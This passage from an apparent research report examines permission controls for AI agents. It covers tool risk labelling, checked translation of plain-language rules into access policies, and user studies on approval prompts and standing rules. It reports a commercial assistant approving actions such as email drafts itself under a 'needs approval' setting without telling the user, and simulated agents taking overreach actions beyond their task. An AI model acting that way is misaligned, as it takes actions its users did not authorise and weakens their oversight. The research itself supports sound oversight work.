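Yan's proxy labels each tool when the agent discovers it and stores the labels. When the agent calls the tool, the proxy applies the strictest rule that matches any of the tool's labels. Suppose a booking service offers a tool that cancels an appointment and texts the patient. If the manager has chosen "ask" for deleting and "allow" for sending, the proxy asks. If the manager has chosen "never" for sending, the proxy blocks the call.

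If the labelling model fails to answer, gives an invalid answer, or has confidence below 0.6, the proxy asks the user instead of acting automatically, as it does when a rule is missing. This does not catch wrong labels that the model assigns with high confidence.

Suppliers could label their own tools using the hints in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), but 26% of the 98,291 tools that Trofimov and Novikov examined had no hints at all. Excluding one publisher that accounted for almost half the tools, the share was 47%. The only hint about risk is whether a tool is destructive, which has no meaning for a read-only tool. Only 12.9% of the tools had a destructive or non-destructive label that applied. No hint covers spending or private data, although MCP's maintainers listed a draft proposal for sensitivity labels in March 2026. They also reported that no client showed the existing hints in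 its approval prompts.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes requiring suppliers to label their tools and allowing "unsure" as a value, which would trigger a confirmation request. This would let honest suppliers admit doubt, but an open market would still need a way to establish which labels to trust.

Asking the user for approval whenever a tool lacks a safety label is safe but can produce many prompts. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) paired 269 destructive tools with 25 open-source applications. Tools counted as destructive if they could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary code. In 60.7% of the pairs, the default settings required no human approval. If every application asked unless the supplier had marked the tool as safe, this would fall to 5.4%. But for harmless tools that a rule-based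 filter had flagged as possibly destructive, prompts would rise from 32.5% to 82.6% of pairs.

### How accurately a model assigns the labels

Yan collected 538 tools from 36 MCP servers and selected 120, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people independently labelled all 120 and agreed closely, with scores of 0.88 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. Yan used 20 tools to refine the instructions for the labelling model, claude-sonnet-5, and held out the other 100 for testing.

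On the held-out tools, the model found the main action in 90.0% of cases and exactly the right set of action types in 69.0%. It matched the human labels for data sensitivity in 77.8% of cases and for externality in 86.9%. A representative sample would probably contain more easy tools and give higher figures.

The 69.0% matters because the strictest rule can apply only if the model finds the label that triggers it. If the model correctly labels the cancellation tool's main action as "delete" but misses "send", a "never" rule for sending has no effect. An extra label is less dangerous because it can only make the outcome stricter.

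Yan also compared the model with three simpler methods on all 120 tools. This comparison slightly favours the model because it includes the 20 tools used to refine its instructions.

| Method | How it labels a tool | Exact set of action types | Main action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Interprets the name, description and input schema | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Keywords | Looks for set words in the name and description | 43.3% | 78.3% |
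| OAuth-style scopes | Picks read, write or admin, then adds the actions that scope covers | 16.7% | 75.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | Copies the labels of the tool with the most similar text | 43.3% | 45.8% |

Keywords identify the main action fairly well, but the model has a larger advantage over them in finding the whole set of actions. OAuth-style scopes usually include the right action but rarely match the right set, which fits how broad they are.

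The model is also inconsistent on hard cases. Yan ran it ten times on each of ten difficult tools, and five of the tools got different action labels across the runs. The labels for ten clear tools never changed. Because the proxy stores the first answer, each practice would see consistent behaviour, but two practices with the same tools and rules might get different protection.

Yan simulated a "never" rule for each action type to see what effect the errors would have in use. The model missed 14% of the tools that the rule should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. When low confidence prompted a question to the user, the share of tools that could wrongly pass without review fell to 11%, but unnecessary interruptions rose to 7%. The improvement was small because only three of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold. The questions also help only if the user refuses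 the action.

Yan concludes that the model is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. But a product with a fixed set of tools doesn't have to depend on the model. The dental practice's vendor could have a person check the labels before release, as Yan did for the actions in the experiment, and again whenever a tool changes. Automatic labelling is harder to avoid when an agent finds new tools as it works.

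### What the labels leave out

The model and the three people judged each tool by its name, description and input schema. None of them looked at the code, so even perfect agreement would not show that a tool does only what its label suggests.

Tool descriptions are often wrong. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a model to compare descriptions with code for 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. They found a mismatch in 9.93% of the tools, and another 11.3% had no description. Their method was right in about 97% of 400 cases checked by hand. Many of the mismatched descriptions described features that didn't exist, but about a quarter of the mismatches were undisclosed side effects, which are a more serious problem when grouping tools by consequence.

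In one of their examples, a tool described as converting a "local PDF file" to text uploaded the file to an outside service. If the dental practice used this tool for scanned referral letters, a model reading the description would have no reason to label it "send", so a "never" rule for sending would not block the upload and R4 would fail. AgentBound can block the tool's network access, which would stop the upload even if the label were wrong.

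A label can also be correct but too general, because it applies to every call of a tool. For example, a database tool that accepts any command can look up a phone number in one call and delete every appointment in the next. Yan labels tools by the strongest capabilities in their descriptions, so this tool would be labelled as deleting, and a "never" rule for deleting would also block the harmless lookup. Checking the arguments of each call would distinguish lookups from deletions, but Yan's labelling model doesn't receive the arguments. The vendor can avoid the problem by offering separate tools for looking up and deleting.

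### Sorting the dental practice's tools

Yan's scheme would probably sort the five tools as follows.

| Tool | Labels | Category |
|---|---|---|
| `read_calendar` | Read; own environment | None, unless appointments count as health data |
| `read_contacts` | Read; own environment | None, unless contact details count as private |
| `read_patient_notes` | Read; health data; own environment | Access private information |
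| `send_message` | Send; affects other people | Send or publish information |
| `pay_invoice` | Spend; financial data; affects money | Spend money |

Someone who knows the dental practice should check the tool labels. For example, a general calendar service describes its tool as reading events, but at this practice those events show which patients are having root canals and when. If the vendor therefore moves the tool to the "access private information" group, one rule covers both the calendar and the patient notes. The manager could then no longer let the agent read the calendar without approval while requiring approval for the notes.

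For R3, "spend money" is a useful switch but contains no amounts, so the practice still needs the Cedar policy and the weekly counter.

"Send or publish information" is too broad for R2 because none of its three settings links the recipient to the appointment. "Allow" lets the agent message anyone, "never" stops all reminders, and "ask" makes the manager approve each reminder.

The narrow `send_reminder` tool belongs to the sending category. Because the strictest rule takes precedence, the manager cannot choose "never" for sending and still allow reminders. The vendor would have to split the category into "send standard reminders to patients" and "send anything else". The manager could then allow the first and choose "never" for the second.

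## Turning plain-language rules into a policy and checking the translation

A model can write the Cedar policy for R3 from the manager's sentence within seconds. Checking that the policy means the same as the sentence is harder, because only the manager knows what the sentence means, and the manager cannot read Cedar.

### What counts as a correct translation

A request is one concrete action together with every fact that the policy may use, for example "pay Dentalia €180 when the practice has already paid €320 this week". A policy allows or denies each possible request. A translation is correct if the policy allows exactly the requests that the manager's sentence allows. Two policies are equivalent if they allow exactly the same requests, even if their text looks quite different.

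R3 covers every combination of payee, amount and weekly total, so nobody can check the requests one by one. A solver can compare two Cedar policies over all of them at once, because it can turn both into formulas. But it can't compare a policy with an English sentence until someone writes down formally what the sentence means, which is the original translation problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) says that, for agents in general, enforcing a policy does not show that the policy captures what the user wanted, and that verifying this is still an open research problem.

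### Why a policy that reads well can still be wrong

Validators catch misspelt names and broken syntax. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, describe four errors that validators miss when a model writes Rego. In the dental practice they could look like this:

- The model leaves out a prohibition. For "never pay an unlisted supplier" it only sets the default to "deny", which has no effect once some other rule allows the payment.
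- It drops a condition, so "listed suppliers" becomes "suppliers".
- It replaces a particular person with a role. "The patient concerned" becomes anyone with the role "patient", and the agent can send one patient's reminder to another.
- It sets no default. Rego then returns "undefined" for a request that no rule covers, and a careless enforcement point may treat that as permission.

When Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy gave Claude a single prompt and ran no further checks, it got the prohibition wrong in five of eight policies that needed one. It also left out the ownership condition (as in "their own records") in three of five. These are small samples, but most of the errors let the agent do more than the plain-language rule allows.

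*Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) describes a round-trip test on 587 access policies for Amazon Web Services. A model explained each policy in English and then, in a fresh context, rebuilt the policy from that explanation alone. A solver compared the rebuilt policy with the original. According to Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, the two were equivalent in 45.8% of cases for models without reasoning and 93.7% for reasoning models. The models in this test worked from complete explanations they had written themselves. A manager's sentence leaves out much more, and a better model cannot recover the missing details.

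### How AutoCedar checks a policy against approved statements

AutoCedar, built by Vatsa and colleagues, splits the requirements into small statements and has a reviewer approve each one, rather than a whole policy. It then calculates from these statements what the policy must and must not allow. A model writes the policy only after these steps. *nl2spec* (2023), which translates plain language into formulas about the order of events, had already let users correct small sub-translations one at a time.

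AutoCedar starts with the vocabulary. A model proposes a schema, and the reviewer approves or rejects each piece. In an example from Vatsa and colleagues, a musician lets "band members" download her album. If the schema gave each user a role called "band member", a member of any band could download it. The model instead gave each album a band and each band a list of members. No later check could have caught the wrong version, because every later check uses the same vocabulary. R2 could go wrong in the same way, because the schema needs to link each appointment to its patient.

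Next, a model works out which actions each sentence concerns and writes each condition in Cedar. Suppose the manager expresses R3 in four sentences:

| Manager's sentence | Its role | Condition in Cedar |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may pay listed suppliers. | One way to allow a payment | `resource in SupplierList::"approved"` |
| No invoice may exceed €200. | Restricts every payment | `context.amount <= 20000` |
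| Payments may not exceed €500 a week. | Restricts every payment | `context.paid_this_week + context.amount <= 50000` |
| The agent makes no other payments. | Makes the list of allowed payments complete | None |

The reviewer sees each condition in plain English next to its source sentence. (The table leaves out minimum and maximum values for the two numbers. Without them, a huge weekly total would make Cedar's addition fail, and AutoCedar rejects conditions that can cause errors.)

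From the approved conditions, ordinary software calculates two limits for each kind of action:

- The floor is the set of requests that the policy must allow. For R3, these are payments that meet all three conditions.
- The ceiling is the most that the policy may allow. Because the fourth sentence makes the list complete, the ceiling for R3 is the same as the floor.

The solver then checks that the policy allows every request in the floor and no request outside the ceiling.

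If the manager had left out the fourth sentence, AutoCedar would prompt the manager to say whether the list was complete. If the manager said no, the ceiling would contain only the two restrictions on amounts, and a policy that let the agent pay €150 to a stranger would pass.

Now suppose that the model writes this policy:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"practice",
  action == Action::"pay_invoice",
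  resource in SupplierList::"approved"
) when {
  context.amount <= 20000 &&
  context.paid_this_week <= 50000
};
```

It has the right suppliers and both of the right numbers, and it passes Cedar's validator. But it compares the weekly limit with what the practice has already paid and ignores the invoice in question. The policy still allows everything in the floor, so that check succeeds. The ceiling check fails, and the solver could return this counterexample, a concrete request that the policy decides differently from what was intended:

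- Payee: Dentalia, which is on the list
- Amount: €180
- Already paid this week: €450
- Policy: allow
- Ceiling: deny, because the total would be €630

AutoCedar sends the counterexample back to the model and tells it to tighten the policy. If the policy had refused a payment inside the floor, AutoCedar would have told the model to loosen it. The model cannot change the floor or the ceiling. If it finds no passing policy within the attempt limit, 20 by default, AutoCedar returns no policy.

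The result is a proof that the policy matches the approved statements, so it can't catch a mistake in the statements themselves. Before a reviewer sees a condition, the solver checks that it allows some requests, doesn't allow all of them and causes no errors. A wrong condition can still pass these checks. For limits on a rate, AutoCedar also checks only that the condition names the counter and the threshold. If the model had made its mistake in the weekly condition itself, `context.paid_this_week <= 50000` would pass this check. The ceiling would then contain the same mistake, and the solver would certify a policy that lets the practice spend up to €700 a week. Only the reviewer could prevent this, by noticing that "the amount already paid this week is at most €500" doesn't mean the same as "payments may not exceed €500 a week".

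AutoCedar also checks only the kinds of action that the requirements mention. If the manager wrote nothing about deleting appointments and the model added a rule that let the agent delete them, no floor or ceiling would apply and the rule would stay in the policy. A vendor could close this gap with a separate check that the policy allows no action outside an approved list.

### How well AutoCedar works

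Vatsa and colleagues compared AutoCedar with direct generation, in which the same model, GPT-6-Luna, writes the policy straight from the text.

| Test | AutoCedar | Direct generation |
|---|---|---|
| Policies equivalent to the reference, out of 200 | 178 | 132 |
| Requests from real requirements that the generated schema can express, out of 316 | 270 | 253 |
| Correct decisions on those requests | 268 of 270 | 109 of 253 |

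For the 200 cases, a program compiled the reference policies from structured specifications, and a model rewrote each specification as ordinary prose. Both methods received the correct schema. AutoCedar finished 197 cases, and every policy passed its own floor and ceiling checks. Nineteen still differed from the reference because the floor or ceiling was wrong. In 17 of these, the floor required the policy to allow something that the reference denies. The solver removed mistakes in writing the policy but could not remove mistakes in understanding the text, which mostly granted too much access. The rewritten prose was also more explicit than real requirements usually are, so 89% is probably higher than AutoCedar would score on them.

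The real requirements came from a course registration system, a conference management system and iTrust, a health record system. For these, each method had to write its own schema. Most of the large gap in correct decisions comes from iTrust, where direct generation used such general resources and actions that its policy decided only 51 of 189 requests correctly. On the other two systems, direct generation could express 64 of the 108 requests and decided 58 of those correctly. AutoCedar did better there mainly because it could express 89.

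Vatsa and colleagues also built CedarBench, a set of 221 tasks on subjects such as code repositories, hotel chains and clinical data. Each task supplies the schema and the formal checks, so it tests only whether a model can find a policy that passes. AutoCedar solved all 221 with both models tried, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, in under three attempts and for less than five cents per task on average. On 100 of the tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 85 when given only the schema and the prose, 94 with the solver's raw feedback, and all 100 with AutoCedar's instructions to tighten or loosen the policy. These results suggest that models can write a passing policy cheaply once someone has supplied correct formal checks.

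The experiments do not show whether a person can get that target right. AutoCedar accepts either a person or a model as reviewer. A model was the reviewer in the album example, and Vatsa and colleagues state that they have not yet evaluated AutoCedar with human review.

The AutoCedar paper includes a "human-alignment study" with 14 people. Participants saw a requirement, an access request and two anonymous excerpts of Cedar, and chose the excerpt that handled the request better. They preferred AutoCedar's excerpt in 82 of 98 answers and the directly generated excerpt in 8, and the other 8 answers were ties or "neither". This supports the claim that AutoCedar writes better policies, but it doesn't show that a reviewer would reject a wrong condition, because nobody in the study had to approve or reject one.

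### Translating each rule back into English

*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) presents NGAC-IR, which turns every finished rule back into English and compares it with the sentence it came from. Chadwick and Sasse described a similar idea in 2006. In their "virtuous circle", software converts a user's restricted English into machine-readable rules and then back into English, so that the user can see how the computer has understood the policy.

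The target format is Next Generation Access Control (NGAC), which stores a policy as a graph of users, resources and permissions. It comes from NIST, the US government's standards institute. For the calendar half of R1, the steps would be:

1. A model fills in a fixed template: the agent (subject) may (strength) read (action) the calendar (resource). A grammar restricts the model's output, so it can't produce a form that breaks the template.
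2. A compiler that contains no model turns the template into part of the graph. It records which sentence each rule came from.
3. Fixed software writes the rule as an English sentence, such as "The agent may read the calendar".
4. A model compares this sentence with the manager's original and reports whether the original states this rule, with the same resource or a broader, narrower or different one.
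5. If they don't match, a person sees the rule, the original sentence and a one-line reason.

If the model had entered "practice records" as the resource in step 1, step 3 would produce "The agent may read practice records", and the comparison should flag the broader resource. Five further checks that don't use a model look for other warning signs, such as a sentence containing "may" or "must" from which the model extracted no permission or duty.

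Habib and colleagues developed this check because their earlier system, Text2NGAC, tested only the structure of the graph. They had planted 120 errors in correct graphs. Each error gave access to something broader than the sentence allowed, such as a patient's whole record instead of the medical identifier. The structural tests caught 11, or 9.2%, because a graph with the wrong resource is still well formed. The comparison in English caught 109. Across six kinds of planted error, it caught 94.6% of 650 errors and wrongly flagged 2.3% of correct permissions.

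The method also did well on 714 real sentences from public requirements documents, where NGAC-IR's rules were faithful to the sentence in 95.7% of cases, compared with 90.2% for Text2NGAC. It sent 75 sentences (10.5%) to a person for review, including 26 of the 31 sentences it had translated incorrectly. Another 25 were entirely correct, so a reviewer would find nothing wrong in a third of the flagged sentences. Rereading a tenth of the text to find most of the errors seems reasonable.

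However, Habib and colleagues used a generous measure, counting an output as "faithful" even if it had a minor problem, which could include an overly general resource name. For someone setting permissions, such a name can mean too much access, which is the error the planted cases imitated. Only 77.0% of the outputs had no problem at all. The review step flagged only 24 of the 133 sentences with minor problems. Of the five real errors it missed, three were dropped conditions. These can be hard to notice because a sentence such as "Students may register" still sounds like "Students may register before the deadline."

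The three researchers marked the outputs themselves, with help from a model but without knowing which system had produced each one. They used the same model, Qwen3.8-27B, to extract the rules and to compare them. As the judge, it found 26 of the 31 errors. A judge from a different model family found 24, and together the two found 27. The check is therefore less likely to depend on one model's blind spots.

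The larger obstacle for the dental practice is that the template's grammar has no quantities, so NGAC-IR cannot express R3's €200 or €500. It can record conditions, but NIST's enforcement software can't check them. NGAC-IR therefore exports a conditional permission as a permanent one by default, and 98 of 715 permissions granted more access than the text did. Habib and colleagues recommend a strict export, which leaves those permissions out and lists them for another program to enforce. R1 would fit this system well. For R3, a vendor would have to combine the back-translation with a language such as Cedar.

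### Why passing tests is weaker evidence

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, who work at Apple, built two systems that use tests instead of a solver. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes one that extracts six elements from each sentence: the decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose. A model writes Rego code from these elements, and the system compiles the code and generates tests for it. Of 389 statements that the system accepted as access rules, 371 produced code that compiled. Of those, 82.2% passed a test in which the policy should allow a request, and 98.9% passed one in which it should deny a request.

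The tests come from the same six elements as the policy. If the extraction step drops the word "listed" from R3, the policy will allow payments to any supplier and the test will count those payments as correct, so the policy passes. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy plan to separate the two processes for this reason. A policy that denies almost everything would also pass most of the "deny" tests, so 98.9% is weaker evidence that the policies are correct than it seems.

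The structured decomposition system also checks the policy against the original sentence. If the sentence contains a phrase like "their own records", fixed software looks for an ownership condition in the policy and sends the policy back if there is none. This catches extraction errors, but only for the kinds of phrase that somebody has programmed the software to recognize.

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy report that this system produced a correct policy for 50.3% of 372 statements, compared with 15.3% for a single prompt to the same model. Much of the difference comes from statements for which the single prompt produced no code. On the 77 statements where both methods produced a policy, the system was correct for 90.9% and the single prompt for 74.0%. "Correct" means that the policy compiled, met style rules and passed its tests. AutoCedar's 178 of 200 is based on a stricter test, because the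 solver compared each policy with a reference over every possible request.

### What a layperson can check

Some developers expect non-experts to read the policy itself. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that writes Cedar policies from an agent's instructions. The paper cites earlier work for its claim that non-experts can easily read and write Cedar. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy chose Rego partly so that non-technical users could validate the output, but they report no test with such users.

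Experiments with another formal notation suggest caution. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well people could check rules written in signal temporal logic, a language for conditions over time. They asked 62 people, some of whom knew formal methods, whether a set of rules would keep a simulated agent safe and let it finish its task in a game of capture the flag. On average, participants judged 45% of the cases correctly. They tended to approve the rules, so they were more accurate on valid rules than on faulty ones, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right. In a follow-up, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, measured 65% accuracy and found that neither active practice nor feedback made a significant difference.

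Cedar is easier to read than temporal logic, so these figures don't carry over directly. The tendency to approve is more worrying, because it concerns people rather than the notation. AutoCedar's review step shows a plausible condition next to a plausible sentence and asks for approval, so that tendency could do harm there.

A product can instead show the manager what the policy does. The table shows four ways to do this for the incorrect R3 policy from the AutoCedar example.

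| View | What the manager would see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "The agent may pay listed suppliers up to €200 if it has paid no more than €500 this week." | Sounds so much like R3 that the mistake is easy to miss |
| Example requests | "Dentalia, €180, with €450 already paid this week: allowed." | Works only if someone picks a request near the weekly limit |
| Counterexample | The same request, which a solver has found | The solver needs a correct target or a second policy to compare with |
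| Before-and-after difference | "New: the week's payments can now reach €700." | Needs an earlier version that was right |

A model that writes the paraphrase can also misdescribe the policy. *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (2026) reports a case in which the model's summary of three rules wrongly merged two that overlapped. Another model, not a person, judged the accuracy of these summaries. Fixed templates such as NGAC-IR's avoid model errors but produce stiffer English. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes a more detailed explanation that links each part of the sentence to a part of the formula, along with timeline pictures for rules about the order of events.

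No published study seems to have tested whether laypeople find errors in a translated agent policy with any of these views. The closest evidence concerns smart homes. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Trigger-Action Programs Through Novel Visualizations of Program Differences*, gave 107 people sets of rules such as "if Alice falls asleep, lock the front door" and asked which version of a set met a stated goal. About 56% of the participants had some technical background. Each person used one of five displays:

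- the rules alone
- two sets of rules side by side, with the differences in the text highlighted
- flowcharts of the situations in which the two sets behave differently
- questions about what should happen in those situations
- general statements such as "the front door will always be locked"

Reading the rule text worked about as well as any other display when the rules were short and simple, but people who saw differences in behaviour did better when the rules were long and affected each other. In a task about a security camera, for instance, the flowcharts and the questions both led to significantly more correct answers than either display of the rule text. Over all six tasks, people with the flowcharts or the questions also gave more correct answers than people with any of the other three displays, and they took no longer. But no display worked better than the rule text when people had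 to choose among 27 versions. On average, participants solved only 2.9 of the six tasks, and those with better displays were no more confident than the rest.

This favours showing the manager concrete outcomes, at least for R3, where three conditions interact. R1 is short enough for a paraphrase. The study also suggests a way to check a translation without a known correct policy to compare it with. Zhao and colleagues' software finds the situations where two sets of rules differ. A vendor could have two models translate R3 independently and use a solver to search for a request that one policy allows and the other blocks. If only one translation failed to count the current invoice, the manager would see the €180 payment to Dentalia and decide whether it should go through. If both translations contained the same mistake, the comparison would not reveal it.

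It would probably help to ask for the manager's decision before showing the policy's. "Should the agent pay this invoice?" gives less of a push towards "yes" than "Is this policy correct?", although nobody has tested this for agent policies either. Fixed software should choose the examples, with values just below, at and just above each limit, because a model that misread the sentence may also overlook the case that would expose the mistake. For R3, four requests would go a long way:

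- Dentalia sends an invoice for exactly €200, the first of the week.
- Dentalia sends an invoice for €200.01.
- Dentalia sends an invoice for €180 when the practice has already paid €450.
- An unlisted firm sends an invoice for €50.

Answering such questions takes the manager a minute or two when the policy is new. Most products don't offer them yet. Michael and Roesner found almost no formally grounded policies in the commercial agents they examined, and a solver has nothing to compare without one.

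Later changes are easier to check than the first version. If the manager raises the limit per invoice from €200 to €250, AutoCedar withdraws approval only from that condition and keeps the others, then checks the new policy against all of them. The only difference the manager should see is that the agent can now pay listed suppliers between €200.01 and €250 within the same weekly limit. If the list of differences also includes a week with €600 of payments, the new version has changed something the manager didn't request.

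## Deciding when people set rules and when they approve single actions

Even a correct policy can leave a decision open. If R3 requires a person's approval for invoices over €200, someone still has to decide whether to approve a €250 bill from Dentalia. The manager could instead have ruled out such bills in advance, or let a model decide. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how much protection each choice offers.

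### Four ways to decide

Products can use any of these methods, and many mix them:

- The person approves every action. The manager sees the real payee and amount, and may know something that no rule contains, such as that Dentalia phoned yesterday about a wrong bill. Each action costs attention.
- The person sets standing rules. The manager decides once, and the rule gives the same answer when the manager is busy or away. But the manager has to write it without knowing which cases will come up.
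- A model reviews each action in the person's place (auto-review). It can compare an action with the task and judge cases that nobody foresaw, without interrupting anyone. Its reasons may be hidden, and it applies the same general idea of risk to everybody.
- A model predicts what this particular person would decide, based on earlier decisions. This adapts to the person, but it needs a history to learn from and can repeat the person's bad habits.

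In practice, agents often offer only approval of every action or auto-review. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that needed a permission, and they found no way to approve anything in advance. Even under the Claude chatbot's "Needs approval" setting, Claude sometimes approved an action itself, such as creating an email draft, without telling the user. The user could prevent this only by cutting off access to the tool. OpenAI's Codex had a visible switch for auto-review, which was off by default and applied to all tools in a session.

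The usual objection to approving every action is that people who get too many prompts stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) questioned 16 people before a test of their permission system. Thirteen said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that how closely they watched an agent depended on their time and tiredness as well as the risk. Both findings are self-reported, and many participants already used AI tools at work. Still, they suggest that fewer prompts would give people better control. Yan had people from outside the software industry try a design meant to achieve this.

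### Yan's experiment with 113 people

In August 2026, Yan had 113 US adults supervise a simulated assistant through one scripted day. The assistant sorted the inbox and calendar in the morning, arranged a trip to the airport in the afternoon and finished the travel plans in the evening. The day's goals required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven were overreach, or actions beyond the task, such as buying a $25 lounge pass. Every participant saw the same plain description of each action, including the data, recipient or amount.

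The participants used one of three designs:

- 34 people allowed or denied every action.
- 44 people had auto-review. Before the study, claude-sonnet-5 had judged each action against the task. It allowed eight and passed ten on to the participant, including all seven overreach actions.
- 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of Yan's four consequence categories. The five actions outside the categories ran automatically.

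| Average result | Approve every action | Auto-review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Runtime prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for differences between the actions and their order, Yan found that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), which let through about 1.4 more unwanted actions per person. Standing rules also blocked 14.5 points less than auto-review (3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. Most required actions went ahead in all three groups.

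Participants reported a high level of control with all three designs, and none of their ratings differed reliably between standing rules and the other two. A vendor therefore can't treat a manager's satisfaction as evidence that the manager's limits work.

#### Most of the rules were "ask"

The 35 people with standing rules made 140 choices, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen people chose "ask" for all four categories.

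These participants faced 245 overreach actions. "Never" rules blocked 31 of them and "allow" rules let 15 run. "Ask" rules turned the remaining 199 into runtime prompts, and participants approved 133 of these, which made up most of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

Broad categories explain some of the "ask" rules. Three of the four categories covered both required actions and overreach, so "never" would have blocked something useful and "allow" would have let something unwanted through. But 23 of 35 people also chose "ask" for private information, a category that contained only overreach, although they couldn't know that when they set the rule. Participants often avoided a firm rule even when they had clear views. Before the task, they had judged two examples from each category. In 22 cases, someone answered "always" to both examples or "never" to both, but they set the matching rule in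 only 11 of those cases.

It is harder to explain why people with standing rules approved more of the prompts they saw. Selection may explain some of the difference, because a person who strongly objected to an action could have chosen "never" and would then have seen no prompt. But it can't explain all of it, because overreach actions, prompted or not, ran 60% of the time under standing rules and 40% of the time when people were asked about every action. Hurried clicking doesn't seem to be the cause, since people with standing rules spent about nine seconds on each prompt, compared with about eight for those asked about every action.

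Setting rules may have made people feel that the assistant was already working within their limits, but Yan did not collect reasons. Participants sometimes changed their minds, approving 24 of the 56 prompts about actions they had said "never" to before the task.

#### How far the result reaches

Overreach was not always harmful. In the group asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and many people would welcome such a call. Yan classified actions by whether the task called for them, so part of the "weaker protection" may be help that people were glad to get. But people with standing rules also approved a larger share of prompts for actions that are harder to defend, such as reading their private messages. They approved 17 of 23 of those prompts, compared with 12 of 34 in the other group.

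The day was simulated, so nobody risked their own money or data. The average session took about 11 minutes, which is too short to show what happens after weeks of prompts. The simulation also favoured auto-review by having it pass every overreach action to a person, whereas automatic reviewers in real products miss some.

Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited more for standing rules only. Among the 94 valid participants recruited before that change, the differences were slightly larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, so the later recruitment doesn't seem to have caused the result. However, only 16 of those 94 had standing rules.

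The designs also differed in several ways, including when people decided, how broad each decision was and how many prompts followed. The experiment therefore shows that this design protected people less well than approving every action, not that user-written rules are weak in general.

### Whether fewer prompts mean better control

The argument for fewer prompts is that people have limited attention and should save it for the actions that matter. In Yan's experiment, the group with the most prompts blocked the most overreach, so fewer prompts don't necessarily mean better protection. This doesn't refute the argument, because answering 18 prompts in about two minutes is very different from answering 18 a day for a year.

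People with standing rules saw about seven fewer prompts than people who approved each action. Five of those seven prompts were for actions outside the categories, which would have run whatever rules the person chose. The rules settled only about two of the remaining 13 actions per person.

In reply to the case for standing rules, Yan argues that an "ask" rule only postpones the decision, though it looks like a cautious middle option between "allow" and "never". The person then has to decide when the agent has a specific proposal and they want to finish the task. An overseer who chooses "ask" everywhere spends time on rules and still has to judge almost every case.

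It is also uncertain whether standing rules saved time, because the difference in total time between using them and approving every action could easily be chance. Setting the four rules took about half a minute. Yan expects the savings to add up over longer use because people set the rules only once. That is plausible, but the time saved would not prevent overreach.

### Predicting the person's decision

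If people won't settle decisions in advance, a model might do it for them. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 people in the US and kept the answers of 203. They asked each person to imagine training a personal assistant for tasks such as booking a flight or preparing a tax return. The assistant listed the data it wanted to share with a tool, and the person chose one of four answers for each item:

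- Yes, always share.
- Yes, but ask me next time.
- No, but ask me next time.
- No, never share.

Each person answered 20 such questions from areas like health, travel and finance. In five of them, the assistant also asked for data that the task didn't need. The study covered only data sharing, so it provides no direct evidence about payments or deletions.

About 97% of participants shared at least one unnecessary item, and nobody answered appropriately for every item. Participants shared about 78% of the items they wrongly believed the assistant needed, and even shared more than a third of the items they had correctly marked as unnecessary.

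The assistant's mistakes made people more careful. When its requests included unnecessary data, the proportion of participants who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68.0% to 78.8%, while the proportion who chose "always share" at least once fell from 82.8% to 74.4%. A manager who sets rules while the agent is behaving well may therefore choose looser ones than they would after seeing it make a mistake.

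Prediction depends on people being consistent, and they were most consistent on subjects where a wrong guess would usually do little damage. About 85% of participants either allowed everything or refused everything for entertainment and smart home data, but only 32% to 44% did so for shopping, finance and travel. On those three subjects, people often made finer distinctions, such as sharing their savings goals but not their bank account numbers.

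Wu and colleagues' predictor combines two methods. The first gives a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, the person's earlier decisions and some background, such as age group and attitude to privacy. The second, collaborative filtering, finds people who made similar decisions and predicts that this person will decide as they did. The language model also receives the second method's high-confidence predictions as extra examples.

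| Setting | Accuracy | Requests it decides |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier decisions from this person | 66.9% | All |
| Decisions from one to four earlier tasks | 77.7% | All |
| All available history | 85.1% | All |
| All available history, confident predictions only | 94.4% | 25.9% |

About 69% of the decisions in the test data were "always share", so a program that always gave that answer would have scored slightly higher than the predictor did without any history. The predictor does much better when it has a few earlier decisions to work from.

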